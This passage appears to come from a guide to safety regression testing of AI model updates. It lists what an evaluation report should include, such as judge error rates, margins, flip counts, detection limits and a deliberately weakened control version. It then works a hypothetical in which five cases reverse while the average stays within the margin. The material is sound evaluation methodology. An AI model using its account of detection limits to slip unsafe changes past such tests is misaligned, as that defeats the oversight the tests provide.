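- the number of cases, how the evaluator chose them, which ones are closely related, and whether the claim extends to other cases
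- the number of answers per case from each version, and the treatment of blocked or unfinished answers
- the judge's exact version and instructions, and its error rates on each version's answers
- the margin, the reason for choosing it, and evidence that the evaluator fixed it before testing
- the measured change and its interval, separately for unsafe answers and over-refusal
- the number of flips in each direction, and the noise floor from a same-version test
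- the minimum detectable change, both for the average and for a single case
- the rule for single cases, the number of cases flagged and confirmed, and the upper bounds for the severe cases
- whether the test detected a version that the evaluator had deliberately made less safe

For the update that reversed five cases, such a report would give an average rise of 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.95, which is within the one-point margin. It would also list the five cases, each of which went from no unsafe answers in ten to ten in ten, a change that remains significant after correcting for 1,000 tests. The developer could then claim that the average rise was within the margin, but not that the new version was no less safe.
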